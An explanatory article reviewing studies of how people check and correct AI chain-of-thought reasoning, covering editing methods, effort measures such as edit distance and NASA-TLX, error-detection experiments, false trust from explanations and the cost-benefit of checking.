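# How much effort people spend correcting AI reasoning, and how they choose what to edit

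## What does correcting a model's reasoning involve, and how is the effort measured?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, with each token based on all the text before it. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a number. When a question takes several steps, many models write out the steps before the answer. These written steps are called the chain of thought, or chain for short. Readers can check the chain to find where the reasoning went wrong, which a wrong answer alone doesn't show. In some systems they can also edit it.

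There is little research on people who correct AI reasoning, and it is recent. The usual measures of effort come from the much larger body of research on machine translation, where professionals have revised machine output since at least the 1990s. In a chain of reasoning, a mistake halfway through a calculation also makes the lines after it wrong, which is mostly not a problem in a translated sentence. If a person fixes only the first wrong line, the model receives a text that contradicts itself. Whether editing a chain is worth the time depends largely on how often people do this and what the model then does.

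### An order for pens

Take an order for 12 boxes of 8 pens at £3 a pen, less 10%, plus £5 for delivery. Suppose that a model, asked for the total, writes five sentences:

1. 12 × 8 = 96 pens.
2. 96 × 3 = 278.
3. 10% of 278 is 27.8.
4. 278 − 27.8 = 250.2.
5. 250.2 + 5 = 255.2.

The model's answer is £255.20. The second sentence is wrong because 96 × 3 is 288. With that corrected, the discount is £28.80, the discounted pens cost £259.20 and the total is £264.20, so the model's answer is £9 too low.

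Each sentence here is one step. The second step is the first error, meaning the earliest wrong step in the chain. The three steps after it are dependent steps, because they use its result and inherit its error. Their arithmetic is correct, since 10% of 278 is 27.8 and 278 minus 27.8 is 250.2. A reader who works backwards from the answer therefore passes three correct calculations before reaching the wrong one. Identifying the step that contains the error is called localization, and it takes more than a feeling that £255.20 is too low.

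### Four ways to put it right

Direct editing means changing the text of the chain, such as replacing 278 with 288. The user may also correct or delete the steps that depend on that number, or leave them alone. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user edits the chain as in a word processor with tracked changes. A program compares the old and new text and separates the edit from the parts before and after it. It puts asterisks around the edited words for emphasis, trims stock phrases such as "to solve this" from the part before, and masks numbers outside the edit so that the model does not fall back on its earlier output. A second language model condenses the result. The first model then receives the condensed chain and the original question as a new request, and redoes the calculation with the user's correction, writing a new chain and answer.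 The paper reports that people mostly edit incorrect steps in the middle of the chain.

With step feedback, the user comments on one step ("96 × 3 is 288") instead of editing the text, and the model rewrites what follows. The user still has to find the error but doesn't have to correct the steps that depend on it. In a stricter version, the model stops after every step and waits for approval. Zhou and colleagues considered that design but dropped it because the constant pauses made it cumbersome. They add that current models have no built-in way to pause like this, so a developer has to imitate it by running the model one step at a time.

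Most people using a chat window correct a model by reply, sending a new message that explains what was wrong. The user has to describe in words where the error is, and the old chain, including the error, usually stays in the conversation. Zhou and colleagues built their system partly because this method annoyed them. They report that the model often politely concedes the mistake and then repeats it. The wording of the reply matters too. In one of their worked cases, a geometry exercise, both coordinates of a point had the wrong sign. The first reply mentioned only the second coordinate, the model changed only that one, and another reply was needed for the first coordinate.

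Regeneration takes the least effort from the user, who has the model produce new text for either the whole chain or the part after an edit. Someone who regenerates the whole chain does not need to know where the error was or be able to do the sum. However, the model gets no new information and may repeat the mistake or make a different one, and a careful user then has to read a complete new chain. In practice the methods overlap, since direct editing as Zhou and colleagues practise it also ends in regeneration, but from a better starting text.

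### What current products show of the chain

Users can edit a model's reasoning directly only if they can see the whole reasoning chain and the system accepts their altered version. As of late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, do not allow this for their hosted models through their programming interfaces (APIs), which other people's software uses to access the models.

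According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought of a Claude model. Developers get either a summary or an empty field, and the empty field is the default on the newer models, from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it, so correcting a wrong number in the summary would not affect the calculation. The developer and the API exchange the reasoning itself in encrypted form. Within the latest reply, developers may not edit it, reorder it or drop parts of it, and the API ignores any text typed into the empty field.

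Anthropic has removed another way to correct a model's reasoning. On some earlier models, a developer could write the start of the model's reply, including corrected steps, and have the model continue from there. The Claude 4.6 models and their successors reject such requests.

According to its developer guide to reasoning models, OpenAI likewise withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and supplies a summary only to developers who ask for one. Since GPT-6.2, the API also discards a stored piece of reasoning if a developer inserts or rewrites content before it, for example by correcting an earlier tool result. OpenAI does this partly to guard against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

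Open-weight models are different because anyone can download and run them, and whoever runs one controls the text it continues from and can edit that text freely. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks those who offer its open-weight gpt-oss models to others to return the raw chain of thought unless a request excludes it. It adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not do this for the time being.

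With hosted models, people can edit only the worked solution that the model writes in an ordinary reply. The chains in *Deep Interaction* were mostly solutions of this kind. The prompts told the model to give its reasoning steps before the answer, and the corrected steps went into a new question, so the method worked with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 without access to hidden reasoning. Zhou and colleagues list the need for visible steps as a limitation. They have also added the method as an editing mode on SafeWork-R1, an online platform of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which was in an invitation-only trial when they wrote. Users there can edit only the most recent chain, and it locks once they have edited it or sent another message, because changing an earlier chain could contradict later turns.

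The steps shown to a person correcting a hosted reasoning model may therefore be a restatement of hidden reasoning, and even a full chain of reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

### Time, amount of editing and mental effort

Hans Krings's *Repairing Texts* (2001), a book about people correcting machine translation, divided their effort into three kinds, and researchers still use this division. *Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025) defines temporal effort as the total time someone takes to assess and edit a text, technical effort as the number of edits, and cognitive effort as the mental work of finding the errors and deciding how to correct them. Temporal effort includes the other two, since thinking and typing both take time.

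Even in a five-line chain of reasoning, the amount of editing may not reflect the time or mental effort a correction takes. One user sees immediately that 96 × 3 can't end in 78, types 288 and finishes in ten seconds. Another recalculates the whole order twice, wonders whether the discount covers the delivery charge, and makes the same edit after three minutes.

Time is easier to record than edits or mental effort, but the recorded time includes interruptions. Software can count edits exactly. Mental effort, which researchers often call cognitive load, cannot be measured directly. Translation researchers have inferred it from pauses between keystrokes, eye movements and recordings of translators thinking aloud, or have asked people how hard the work was.

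The standard way to ask people how much effort a task took is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a higher number means a heavier load on every scale. In the original version, the person then compares all fifteen pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, from 0 to 5, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the plain average of the six ratings, known as the raw TLX.

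The choice between the plain and weighted versions matters for work on text. Suppose someone who has just corrected a long chain gives 70 for mental demand, 5 for physical demand, 30 for time pressure, 20 for performance, 60 for effort and 45 for frustration. The plain average is 38. If the same person's choices weight mental demand at 5, effort at 4, frustration at 3, performance at 2, time pressure at 1 and physical demand at 0, the weighted score is 53. Editing text takes almost no physical exertion, but physical demand still gets a sixth of the weight in the plain average. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, and a single score of either kind cannot separate the strain of reading a chain from the strain of changing it.

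### Edit distance, and what it leaves out

Edit distance is the usual measure of how much a text was edited. In its basic form, it is the smallest number of character or word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Translation researchers use a variant, the Translation Edit Rate, which also counts moving a phrase as an edit and divides the total by the length of the reference text.

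The result depends on which corrected text serves as the reference. Someone else might solve the pens problem by discounting the price first. £3 less 10% is £2.70, 96 pens at that price come to £259.20, and delivery brings the total to £264.20. That solution is correct but shares almost no lines with the model's chain. Compared with it, the chain seems to need almost complete rewriting, although a repair could start by changing a single number. Researchers who want to measure the editor's work therefore compare the model's text with the editor's corrected version of it.

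Zhou and colleagues do this in the distance they define for edited chains:

D = (1/L) Σ (e − s) · w

L is the number of sentences in the chain. The sum runs over the changed spans of text, which the program finds with a standard file-comparison algorithm. For each span, s and e are the positions of the first and last tokens, so e − s stands for its length. The weight w is 1 for an insertion or a deletion and 2 for a replacement, which is reasonable because replacing a word amounts to deleting one and inserting another.

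The pens chain has five sentences. If every number, word and sign counts as one token, different repairs score as follows.

| Repair | Tokens changed | D |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong product, 278 to 288 | 1 replaced | 0.4 |
| All eight affected numbers | 8 replaced | 3.2 |
| The product, with the last three sentences deleted | 1 replaced, 15 deleted | 3.4 |
| The product, but to another wrong number, 278 to 298 | 1 replaced | 0.4 |

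The eight affected numbers are 278 three times, 27.8 twice, 250.2 twice and 255.2 once. By this measure, the complete repair is eight times as much editing as the minimal one, but it doesn't take eight times as much thought. Once the user has the right product, three new calculations remain, and the other four changes are copying. Deleting the last three sentences scores highest, though it takes one drag of the mouse and no arithmetic. A repair that improves nothing scores the same as one that works, because D doesn't measure whether the new text is right.

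D also depends on the unit of counting. If a whole sentence counted as one token, the minimal repair would still score 0.4, but the complete one would score only 1.6. D is therefore useful for comparing edits within a study that uses one fixed unit, but much less useful for comparing edits across studies. Zhou and colleagues report their main results using other measures, including the correction rate, which is the share of attempted corrections after which the model gets the targeted step right.

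No version of edit distance measures the effort of reading and checking, because that effort doesn't change the text. To change 278 with confidence, a user has to read the order, check that 12 × 8 is 96, do the multiplication and probably look over the rest in case there is a second mistake. Someone who checks every step of a correct chain and rightly changes nothing has an edit distance of zero, the same as someone who never looked. If the checker instead marks the correct chain as wrong (a false alarm), the edit distance may well go up.

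### How well edit counts predict time

With enough timed corrections, researchers can test how well edit counts stand in for effort. Vadehra and colleagues collected such timings for grammar correction, using 5,789 English sentences from two standard test sets. They prepared each sentence in three versions, the original and the outputs of two automatic grammar correctors, which made 17,367 items. Eight professional editors at Scribendi, a text-editing company, corrected the items with instructions to make minimal changes and avoid rewriting. A different editor handled each version of a sentence, and survey software logged the seconds spent on each item. The researchers dropped every correction that took more than 250 seconds, merged duplicates, and kept 14,112.

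They then trained statistical models to predict the editing time from the finished edit. The inputs were the number of edited words, the number and type of edits, the length of the text before and after, and whether the sentence had needed any correction. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.565 with the actual times, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. The number of edited words alone had a correlation of 0.52. Sorting the edits into 25 grammatical types instead of three basic operations raised the correlation from 0.559 to 0.565, and larger neural networks did no better.

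Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for. That share is about 32% for the best model and about 27% for edited words alone, so roughly two thirds of the differences in time came from something that the edits do not show. The models' predictions were off by 16 to 19 seconds on average, a large error given that an average sentence took about 31 seconds from scratch and about 27 after an automatic first pass.

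Some of the missing two thirds is surely noise. Editors were allowed to take breaks in the middle of a batch, and the recorded times could not separate a break from slow work on a hard sentence. Editors also differ in speed, and the models had no information about which of the eight was working. But reading and deciding must account for a good part of the missing two thirds too. Vadehra and colleagues report that sentences needing no correction took about 3.3 seconds less than others even after the model accounted for the edits, and they conclude that judging whether a sentence is wrong takes time of its own. That inference is indirect, because the survey recorded only the total time per sentence and no keystrokes or pauses.

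The time also varied with the kind of edit, which a count that treats all edits alike would obscure. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of spread between sentences) in edits that reword a phrase was associated with about 10 more seconds, compared with 4.6 seconds for punctuation edits and 1.9 for spelling edits.

Vadehra and colleagues also compared their predicted times with human rankings of the output of 33 grammar correctors, which they treat as a rough guide to perceived mental effort. On two sets of texts, correctors that people ranked higher tended to have shorter predicted times, with rank correlations of −0.96 and −0.71. On the other rankings, the relation was weak or went in the opposite direction. This is partly because the researchers had to measure each corrector's output against independent corrections, the same practice that makes the sound alternative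 solution to the pens problem look full of errors.

Scribendi's editors were professionals working on single sentences, where a misplaced comma does not change the meaning of the sentences after it. In a chain of reasoning, replacing one number can require checking every earlier step and revising every later one. The number of edits will probably track time less closely for these chains than it did for Scribendi's editors, though that is a guess from the structure of the task.

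## Do people notice that a chain is wrong, and where?

People have to judge a chain before they can repair it. This takes three separate abilities: noticing that something is wrong, finding the error, and leaving a correct chain alone. Someone who calls every chain wrong will notice every error but is no use as a checker, so how often people notice errors means little without their false-alarm rate.

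Locating the error matters most for editing. In the pens order, a reader who notices the problem but blames the third sentence will change a correct calculation and leave the wrong product in place.

### Six formats for the same problem

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) measured all three abilities in one experiment. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve 140 problems in six formats and kept 27 that it got right in every format. Nine were school arithmetic problems, nine required combining facts from several texts, and nine were logic or symbol puzzles. The chains averaged 3.8 steps.

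The formats differed in their instructions to the model. The first asked for a direct answer without requesting reasoning, and the second used "let's think step by step" to produce a plain chain. The third sampled several chains and took a majority vote. In the fourth, plan-then-solve, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out. In the fifth, it broke the problem into ordered subproblems, and in the sixth, it filled in a template taken from earlier solutions.

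The researchers made 42 faulty chains from nine of the problems by planting exactly one error in each, either a miscalculation or a false premise, and checked each chain by hand. They recruited 50 students from the principal investigator's courses. For the error task, each student saw one problem in all six formats, in random order, with some versions faulty and others intact. The students picked the step most likely to contain an error, or chose "no error" or "I cannot determine".

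| Format | Noticed the error | Right step, among those who named one | False alarms on correct chains | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plain chain | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Several chains and a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Plan-then-solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
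| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

The other five students saw no difference between the formats. The voting format has more judgements because each student judged three of its chains.

The students noticed most of the faulty chains in all six formats. Overall, they flagged 163 of the 173 faulty chains (94%), but they identified the faulty step in only 109 of the 173 (63%). The formats differed far more in how often students found the faulty step than in how often they noticed that a chain was wrong.

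The localization percentages in the table leave out students who missed the error and students who noticed it but couldn't name a step. When all faulty chains are counted, the plain format is still highest at 88% (down from 95.5%), followed by subproblems at 73% (down from 90.5%) and plan-then-solve at 50% (down from 57.1%). An answer of "I cannot determine" counts as noticing the error when the chain is faulty and as a false alarm when it is correct, so some false alarms may be indecision.

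People who found the faulty step usually misclassified the error in it. Lim and colleagues asked everyone who named a step to classify the error, and only 43 of the 109 correct localizations came with a classification that matched the planted error. With plan-then-solve, none of the 12 did. The labels may explain some of the mismatches, since a wrong number can be seen as either a miscalculation or a false premise. Still, an editor who finds the faulty step but misunderstands the error may well replace it with another faulty step.

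The students seemed to understand that an error carries forward. They named a step in a faulty chain 153 times, and in 148 of those cases they said the error affected the final answer. They agreed much less about the roles of the steps. In a separate task, they read four-line chains and picked the key step, which led most directly to the answer, and the supporting step, which supplied an important fact or rule. Lim and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Alpha ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 for the key step and was 0.07 for the supporting step in plain chains.

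### How much weight the counts can bear

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference in localization between plain chains and plan-then-solve. If the formats were equally good, a gap as large as 21 of 22 against 12 of 21 would arise about four times in a thousand, according to a Fisher exact test, a standard test for small counts. The evidence for a difference in false alarms is much weaker. It rests on three answers, and chance would produce a gap that large about four times in ten.

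Even the first figure overstates the evidence, because the test treats every answer as independent. The researchers planted errors in plain and plan-then-solve chains only for the arithmetic and logic problems, so each of these formats had six faulty chains. Two or three awkwardly placed errors in the plan-then-solve set could account for most of the gap. This is more plausible because nobody classified those errors the same way the researchers did.

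The high noticing rates also partly reflect the study's design. Each student saw the same problem at least six times and could compare a faulty version with an intact one. The question implied that there was an error, since it asked which step "most likely contains the incorrect reasoning". In a chain of four steps, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Someone who reads a single chain of sixty steps, and hasn't been told to expect an error, has none of these advantages.

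### Plain text against interactive displays

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Runtao Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from *Deep Interaction*, compared different displays of the same reasoning. The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and excluded four whose average times were implausibly short or long. The remaining 125 each used one display, with about 31 people per display.

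The baseline showed the chain as ordinary text. A second display showed the same text one step at a time, with buttons to go forward and back. A third turned it into pseudo-code, and a fourth drew it as a graph, with quantities as nodes and operations as links. All three interactive displays also put the problem next to the chain, summarized the given numbers and kept each quantity in one colour throughout.

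Every participant judged ten solutions to grade-school maths problems, each four to seven steps long. Nine solutions contained an error, each of a different type, such as a wrong operator, a unit conversion mistake, an invented fact or a missing step. The tenth was correct. Anyone who called a solution wrong had to enter the number of the faulty step.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Correct step identified | Seconds per solution |
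|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People did better with all three interactive displays than with plain text, both at judging whether a chain was wrong and at locating the error. These differences remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. For judging whether a chain was wrong, the effect sizes were r = 0.32 for stepwise text, 0.38 for pseudo-code and 0.51 for the graph, where 0.3 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.5 a large one. Scores on these judgments did not differ significantly among the three interactive displays.

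The time savings may not be real. The graph saved about seven seconds, but the times within each group had a standard deviation of around 40 seconds, and no pair of displays differed significantly. The timings do give a rough estimate of how long checking takes. People took about a minute to judge a short chain, without correcting anything, which is roughly twice as long as Scribendi's editors spent on a sentence.

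Runtao Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for verdicts, localization and response time. Three different measures would hardly ever agree to two decimals, so at least two of these values are probably copying errors. The case for the interactive displays is based on the pairwise comparisons, which do differ from one another.

A bigger problem is that nine in every ten solutions were faulty, so a participant who marked everything wrong would score 90%, higher than any of the four groups. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance and say that a balanced set of 18 would have tired people out. But each person saw only one correct solution, so the study provides almost no evidence about how often people mark correct solutions wrong.

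The verdict scores still put bounds on the share of errors people noticed. Participants with plain text caught about 71% of the errors if they all judged the correct solution rightly, and about 82% if they all judged it wrongly. So these undergraduates, who had all taken mathematics beyond high school, missed between roughly a fifth and three tenths of the errors in solutions to problems meant for children. Lim's students missed only 2 of 24 in plain chains. The longer solutions, the wider range of errors and the lack of a second version to compare probably all contributed to the higher miss rate here.

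### Why structure seems to help in one study and hurt in the other

Lim and colleagues conclude that simple chains are easier to check than more structured ones, while Runtao Zhou and colleagues conclude that structured displays work better than simple text. But Lim's team used a different prompt for each format, so the wording, length and content of the reasoning changed along with the structure, whereas Runtao Zhou's team took one solution and rearranged it on the screen.

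Their baselines also differ. Lim's plain chain appeared as separate steps, and the students chose from a list of those steps, so it was closer to the other study's stepwise text than to its plain text. Dividing a chain into visible steps may help people check it, while adding a plan may give them more to read without making errors easier to find. That would fit both results. A plan might also state a false premise that the solution repeats, so the reader has to choose between two places, though this is a guess that neither team tested.

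Subproblems don't fit this reading neatly. They are heavily structured and had the highest false-alarm rate of the six, yet the students who named a step nearly always named the right one. The effect of structure may depend on whether it divides the work or repeats it, but 21 answers are too few to tell.

The interactive displays also included aids that have little to do with structure, such as a summary of the given numbers next to the chain, which makes it easy to catch a number the model copied wrongly. Runtao Zhou and colleagues didn't test the summary, the colours and the step buttons separately, so the gain from stepwise text can't be credited to the steps alone. And if the graph simply made people more suspicious, that would also have raised their scores, because nearly everything they saw was wrong. Lim's false-alarm figures, though small, show why that possibility matters.

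### Position, length and where people look

Neither study shows whether an error's position affects the chance of finding it. Lim and colleagues note that the location of a planted error may influence checking, but they didn't analyse it. Runtao Zhou and colleagues broke their results down by type of error, not by position, and found no significant difference between displays for any single type. An early error could be easier to notice because more steps depend on it, and any of them might look odd enough to send the reader back. It could also be harder to locate, because the reader might blame one of those later steps instead.

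The two experiments also don't show whether a reader skipped the faulty line or read it and believed it. Lim's website logged the time per item, and the other study logged button clicks as well, but neither team recorded eye movements. Highlighting the line might help a reader who skipped it, but a reader who believed it needs a reason to doubt it.

Reasoning models' own chains are usually much longer than the four to seven steps in these experiments. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that people rated the raw chains of DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model, as the hardest to predict and understand of several kinds of explanation. They also rated these chains highest for mental demand, effort and frustration. Summaries and explanations written afterwards were easier to follow. People could therefore detect errors in raw chains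 much less often than they did in either experiment.

### Does reading the chain make people accept wrong answers?

Participants in those two experiments knew they were looking for errors. In ordinary use, people who read a chain at all do so while deciding whether to believe the answer, and a fluent chain could make a wrong answer more convincing.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on problems that their participants mostly couldn't solve. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed each one eight mathematics, physics or chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged each answer and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

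There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one of four things: R1's full chain, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation arguing both sides. Another model wrote both kinds of explanation afterward.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
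|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full chain | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share in the last column, was highest among people who saw no explanation. This contradicts their conclusion that chains and one-sided explanations increase it. They attribute that group's result to its limited knowledge of the subject, but they recruited all five groups in the same way. The full chain did not change acceptance of wrong answers, and it raised acceptance of right ones by about 15 percentage points. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points.

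Most of these differences are too small to rely on. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of around seven points, without accounting for each person making several judgements. The main text reports no significance tests. The two-sided explanation had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, seven points below the baseline. That is worth testing in a larger experiment, but it doesn't establish that the explanation works.

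People's responses to individual chains give better support for the worry about persuasion. When participants said a full chain had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. People may have rated a chain as helpful because they had already accepted its answer, so the comparison doesn't prove that the chain persuaded them, but it suggests that feeling they understood the AI's reasoning was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

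The effect of a chain may also depend on how well the reader knows the problem. Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 46.7% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 58.9% with the full chain. Those who said they knew the answer immediately judged 80.0% correctly without an explanation and 63.6% with the full chain. Each condition had about 200 judgements split across three subgroups, so these differences could be noise, especially the second.

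Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, ran a much larger preregistered experiment with 559 people. Participants solved ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the US law school admission test, with help from an AI. They submitted their own answers instead of accepting or rejecting the model's. Of the participants, 187 saw only the AI's answer, 189 saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and 183 saw a full chain before the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the models scored five out of ten, so copying the AI every time would have earned half marks.

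Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that seeing the reasoning in either form would improve performance. With summaries, people did no better than with the answer alone, although they trusted the AI more and found it more pleasant to use. With full chains, they did worse. This last result has several possible causes. GPT-5 supplied the answers and summaries in the first two conditions, but it doesn't reveal its full chain, so the researchers used the smaller open-weight model gpt-oss-20b for the third. They matched the two models' scores on the chosen problems, which rules out a difference in answer accuracy but not in the clarity of the writing. People in the full-chain condition also had to press a button to see the answer and could continue without seeing it. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is less confounded because both conditions used the same model.

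Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, planted flaws in the chain itself. Each of their 68 participants judged six AI answers to simple factual questions, three with a sound chain and three with a flawed one. Some chains ended with a sentence expressing confidence in the reasoning, some with one expressing doubt, and the rest with neither. The flaws could be blatant. In the published example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the flawed chain first places Miami in California, then concludes that the city isn't on the West Coast.

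People accepted 94% of the answers that came with sound chains and 86% of those with flawed ones. A flawed chain can still end in the right answer, so the 86% isn't the rate at which people accepted wrong answers. In the Miami example, the answer is "no" in both versions, so a participant could notice the mistake about California and sensibly accept the answer anyway. But someone who means to edit the chain could overlook a wrong step because the answer is right.

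The closing sentence affected acceptance at least as much as the flaw did. Acceptance was 96% after a statement of confidence, 91% with no statement and 84% after a statement of doubt. The 12-point gap between confidence and doubt is larger than the 8-point gap between sound and flawed chains, although the sentence contained no information about whether the steps were correct. Whether the chain appeared at once, after a delay or on request made no significant difference. Many of Sun and colleagues' participants commented that they used the chain to check the answer. One liked seeing the working because "then I could see where the bad information was coming from".

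### Preferred formats and effective ones

Lim and colleagues stress that the format people liked most was not the one that helped them most. The evidence on overall preference is weak, because plan-then-solve got 13 votes and plain chains and subproblems got 11 each. Asked which format made wrong steps easiest to detect, 16 of the 50 students chose the plain chain and only 6 chose plan-then-solve, in line with their results. But asked which format made them most confident when deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 chose plan-then-solve and 4 chose the plain chain.

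In the study of interactive displays, how much participants liked a display matched their performance more closely. Those who used the graph scored best and gave the highest ratings for understanding, finding errors and overall satisfaction. However, each participant used only one display, so they weren't comparing displays. The stepwise text got the highest rating as a way to study maths in future, and the pseudo-code was the most engaging.

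Palod and colleagues found a clearer mismatch. Participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, more than any other explanation. But a different model had written that argument after the answer was produced, and participants accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it. The full chain came from the model that had produced the answer, yet participants rated it as helpful in only 56.5% of cases, the lowest figure.

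Participants in all three of Fernandes and colleagues' conditions also substantially overestimated their own performance, most of all when they saw the full chain. The researchers linked the overestimate to how pleasant participants found the AI to use, not to how much they trusted it.

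## When do people decide to change an output at all?

Someone who notices a mistake in a model's output may still leave it there, and someone who never checks won't notice it in the first place. Either can be a reasonable choice, because checking takes time, many outputs are right and some mistakes do little harm. Economists and psychologists treat such choices as a comparison of costs and benefits. In its simplest form, a person steps in when

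p × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, L is the loss the error would cause, and c is the effort of finding and fixing it, in the same units as the loss.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a clerk at the pen supplier uses a model to price orders like the one for 12 boxes, and one total in ten is £9 too low. The clerk's time costs 30p a minute. Checking the five-line chain takes one minute, and correcting a wrong one takes two more. If the clerk never checks, the shop loses an average of 90p per order (0.1 × £9). Checking costs 30p per order, plus 60p for the one in ten that needs correcting. That averages 36p per order, which is less than the 90p lost without checking, so the clerk should check.

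If the model improves until only one total in fifty is wrong, the expected loss falls to 18p while checking still costs about 31p, so checking no longer pays. For a clerk who finds every error, the two are equal when about 3.6% of totals are wrong. A clerk who finds only 60% of errors breaks even at about 6%, because the minute of checking costs the same whether or not the clerk finds an error.

The length of the chain changes the result even more. At twelve seconds a step, checking a chain of sixty steps takes twelve minutes and costs £3.60. That is four times the expected loss at the original error rate of one wrong quote in ten, so the clerk should send the quote without reading the chain.

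The clerk also spends the time in two stages. Before reading, the clerk must weigh the time for both reading and correction against only a chance of an error. Once the clerk has found a £9 error, the minute of reading is already spent, so only the two minutes of correction count against a certain loss of £9. Those two minutes are worth 60p, so a sensible clerk would correct the £9 error but knowingly leave a 50p one. For the same reason, the clerk may stop partway through a repair, since changing 278 to 288 takes seconds but redoing the steps that depend on it takes longer.

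Nobody does these calculations before reading a draft, but researchers can test whether people check more when checking takes less effort or mistakes have worse consequences.

### Five experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested that claim on 731 people recruited online. Earlier studies had mostly found that people accept wrong AI answers just as often when the AI explains them. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in those studies took about as much effort as doing the task. They expected explanations to help when the task was hard and the explanation was quick to check.

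Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Following the line takes much less effort than solving a 50-by-50-square maze, but only slightly less than solving a 10-by-10 one. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

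The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the large mazes, as the researchers had predicted, but made no difference in the small ones. They had also predicted a reduction in mazes of 25 by 25, but the data didn't clearly show one. When they replaced the highlighted route with a written list of moves ("left, up, right"), which is tedious to trace, people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the route and about as many as with no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

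In the fourth experiment, 114 participants earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. In the fifth, 76 people chose between solving a maze with the suggestion alone for 100 credits and solving it with the route as well for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find when people valued the two options equally. People gave up about 17 credits more for the route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for one described in words.

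The experiment with pay is the best evidence that people choose how hard to look, because the mazes and suggestions were equally difficult at both pay rates. The results with different explanations could have a simpler cause, since a blue line makes an error easier to see even for someone who tries no harder.

Rejecting a suggestion also takes less effort than correcting it. A participant who saw the highlighted route cross a wall could pick another exit at random, and the measure would still count that as avoiding overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues did find, in an unplanned analysis, that the highlighted route raised accuracy in the large mazes. But every wrong suggestion in their study had a visible fault, whereas an error in a chain of thought, such as "96 × 3 = 278", looks as tidy as the correct line. Their account might explain why full chains didn't help the participants in Fernandes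 and colleagues' experiment, since following a long chain about a law-school logic problem may take as much work as solving the problem.

### Nine eye doctors and 432 answers

People in the maze experiments could only accept or reject an exit. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, studied people who could rewrite the model's output. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Three doctors answered each question, each using a different method, for a total of 432 answers. One wrote from scratch, one edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and one could only revise a GPT-4o draft by typing instructions to the model.

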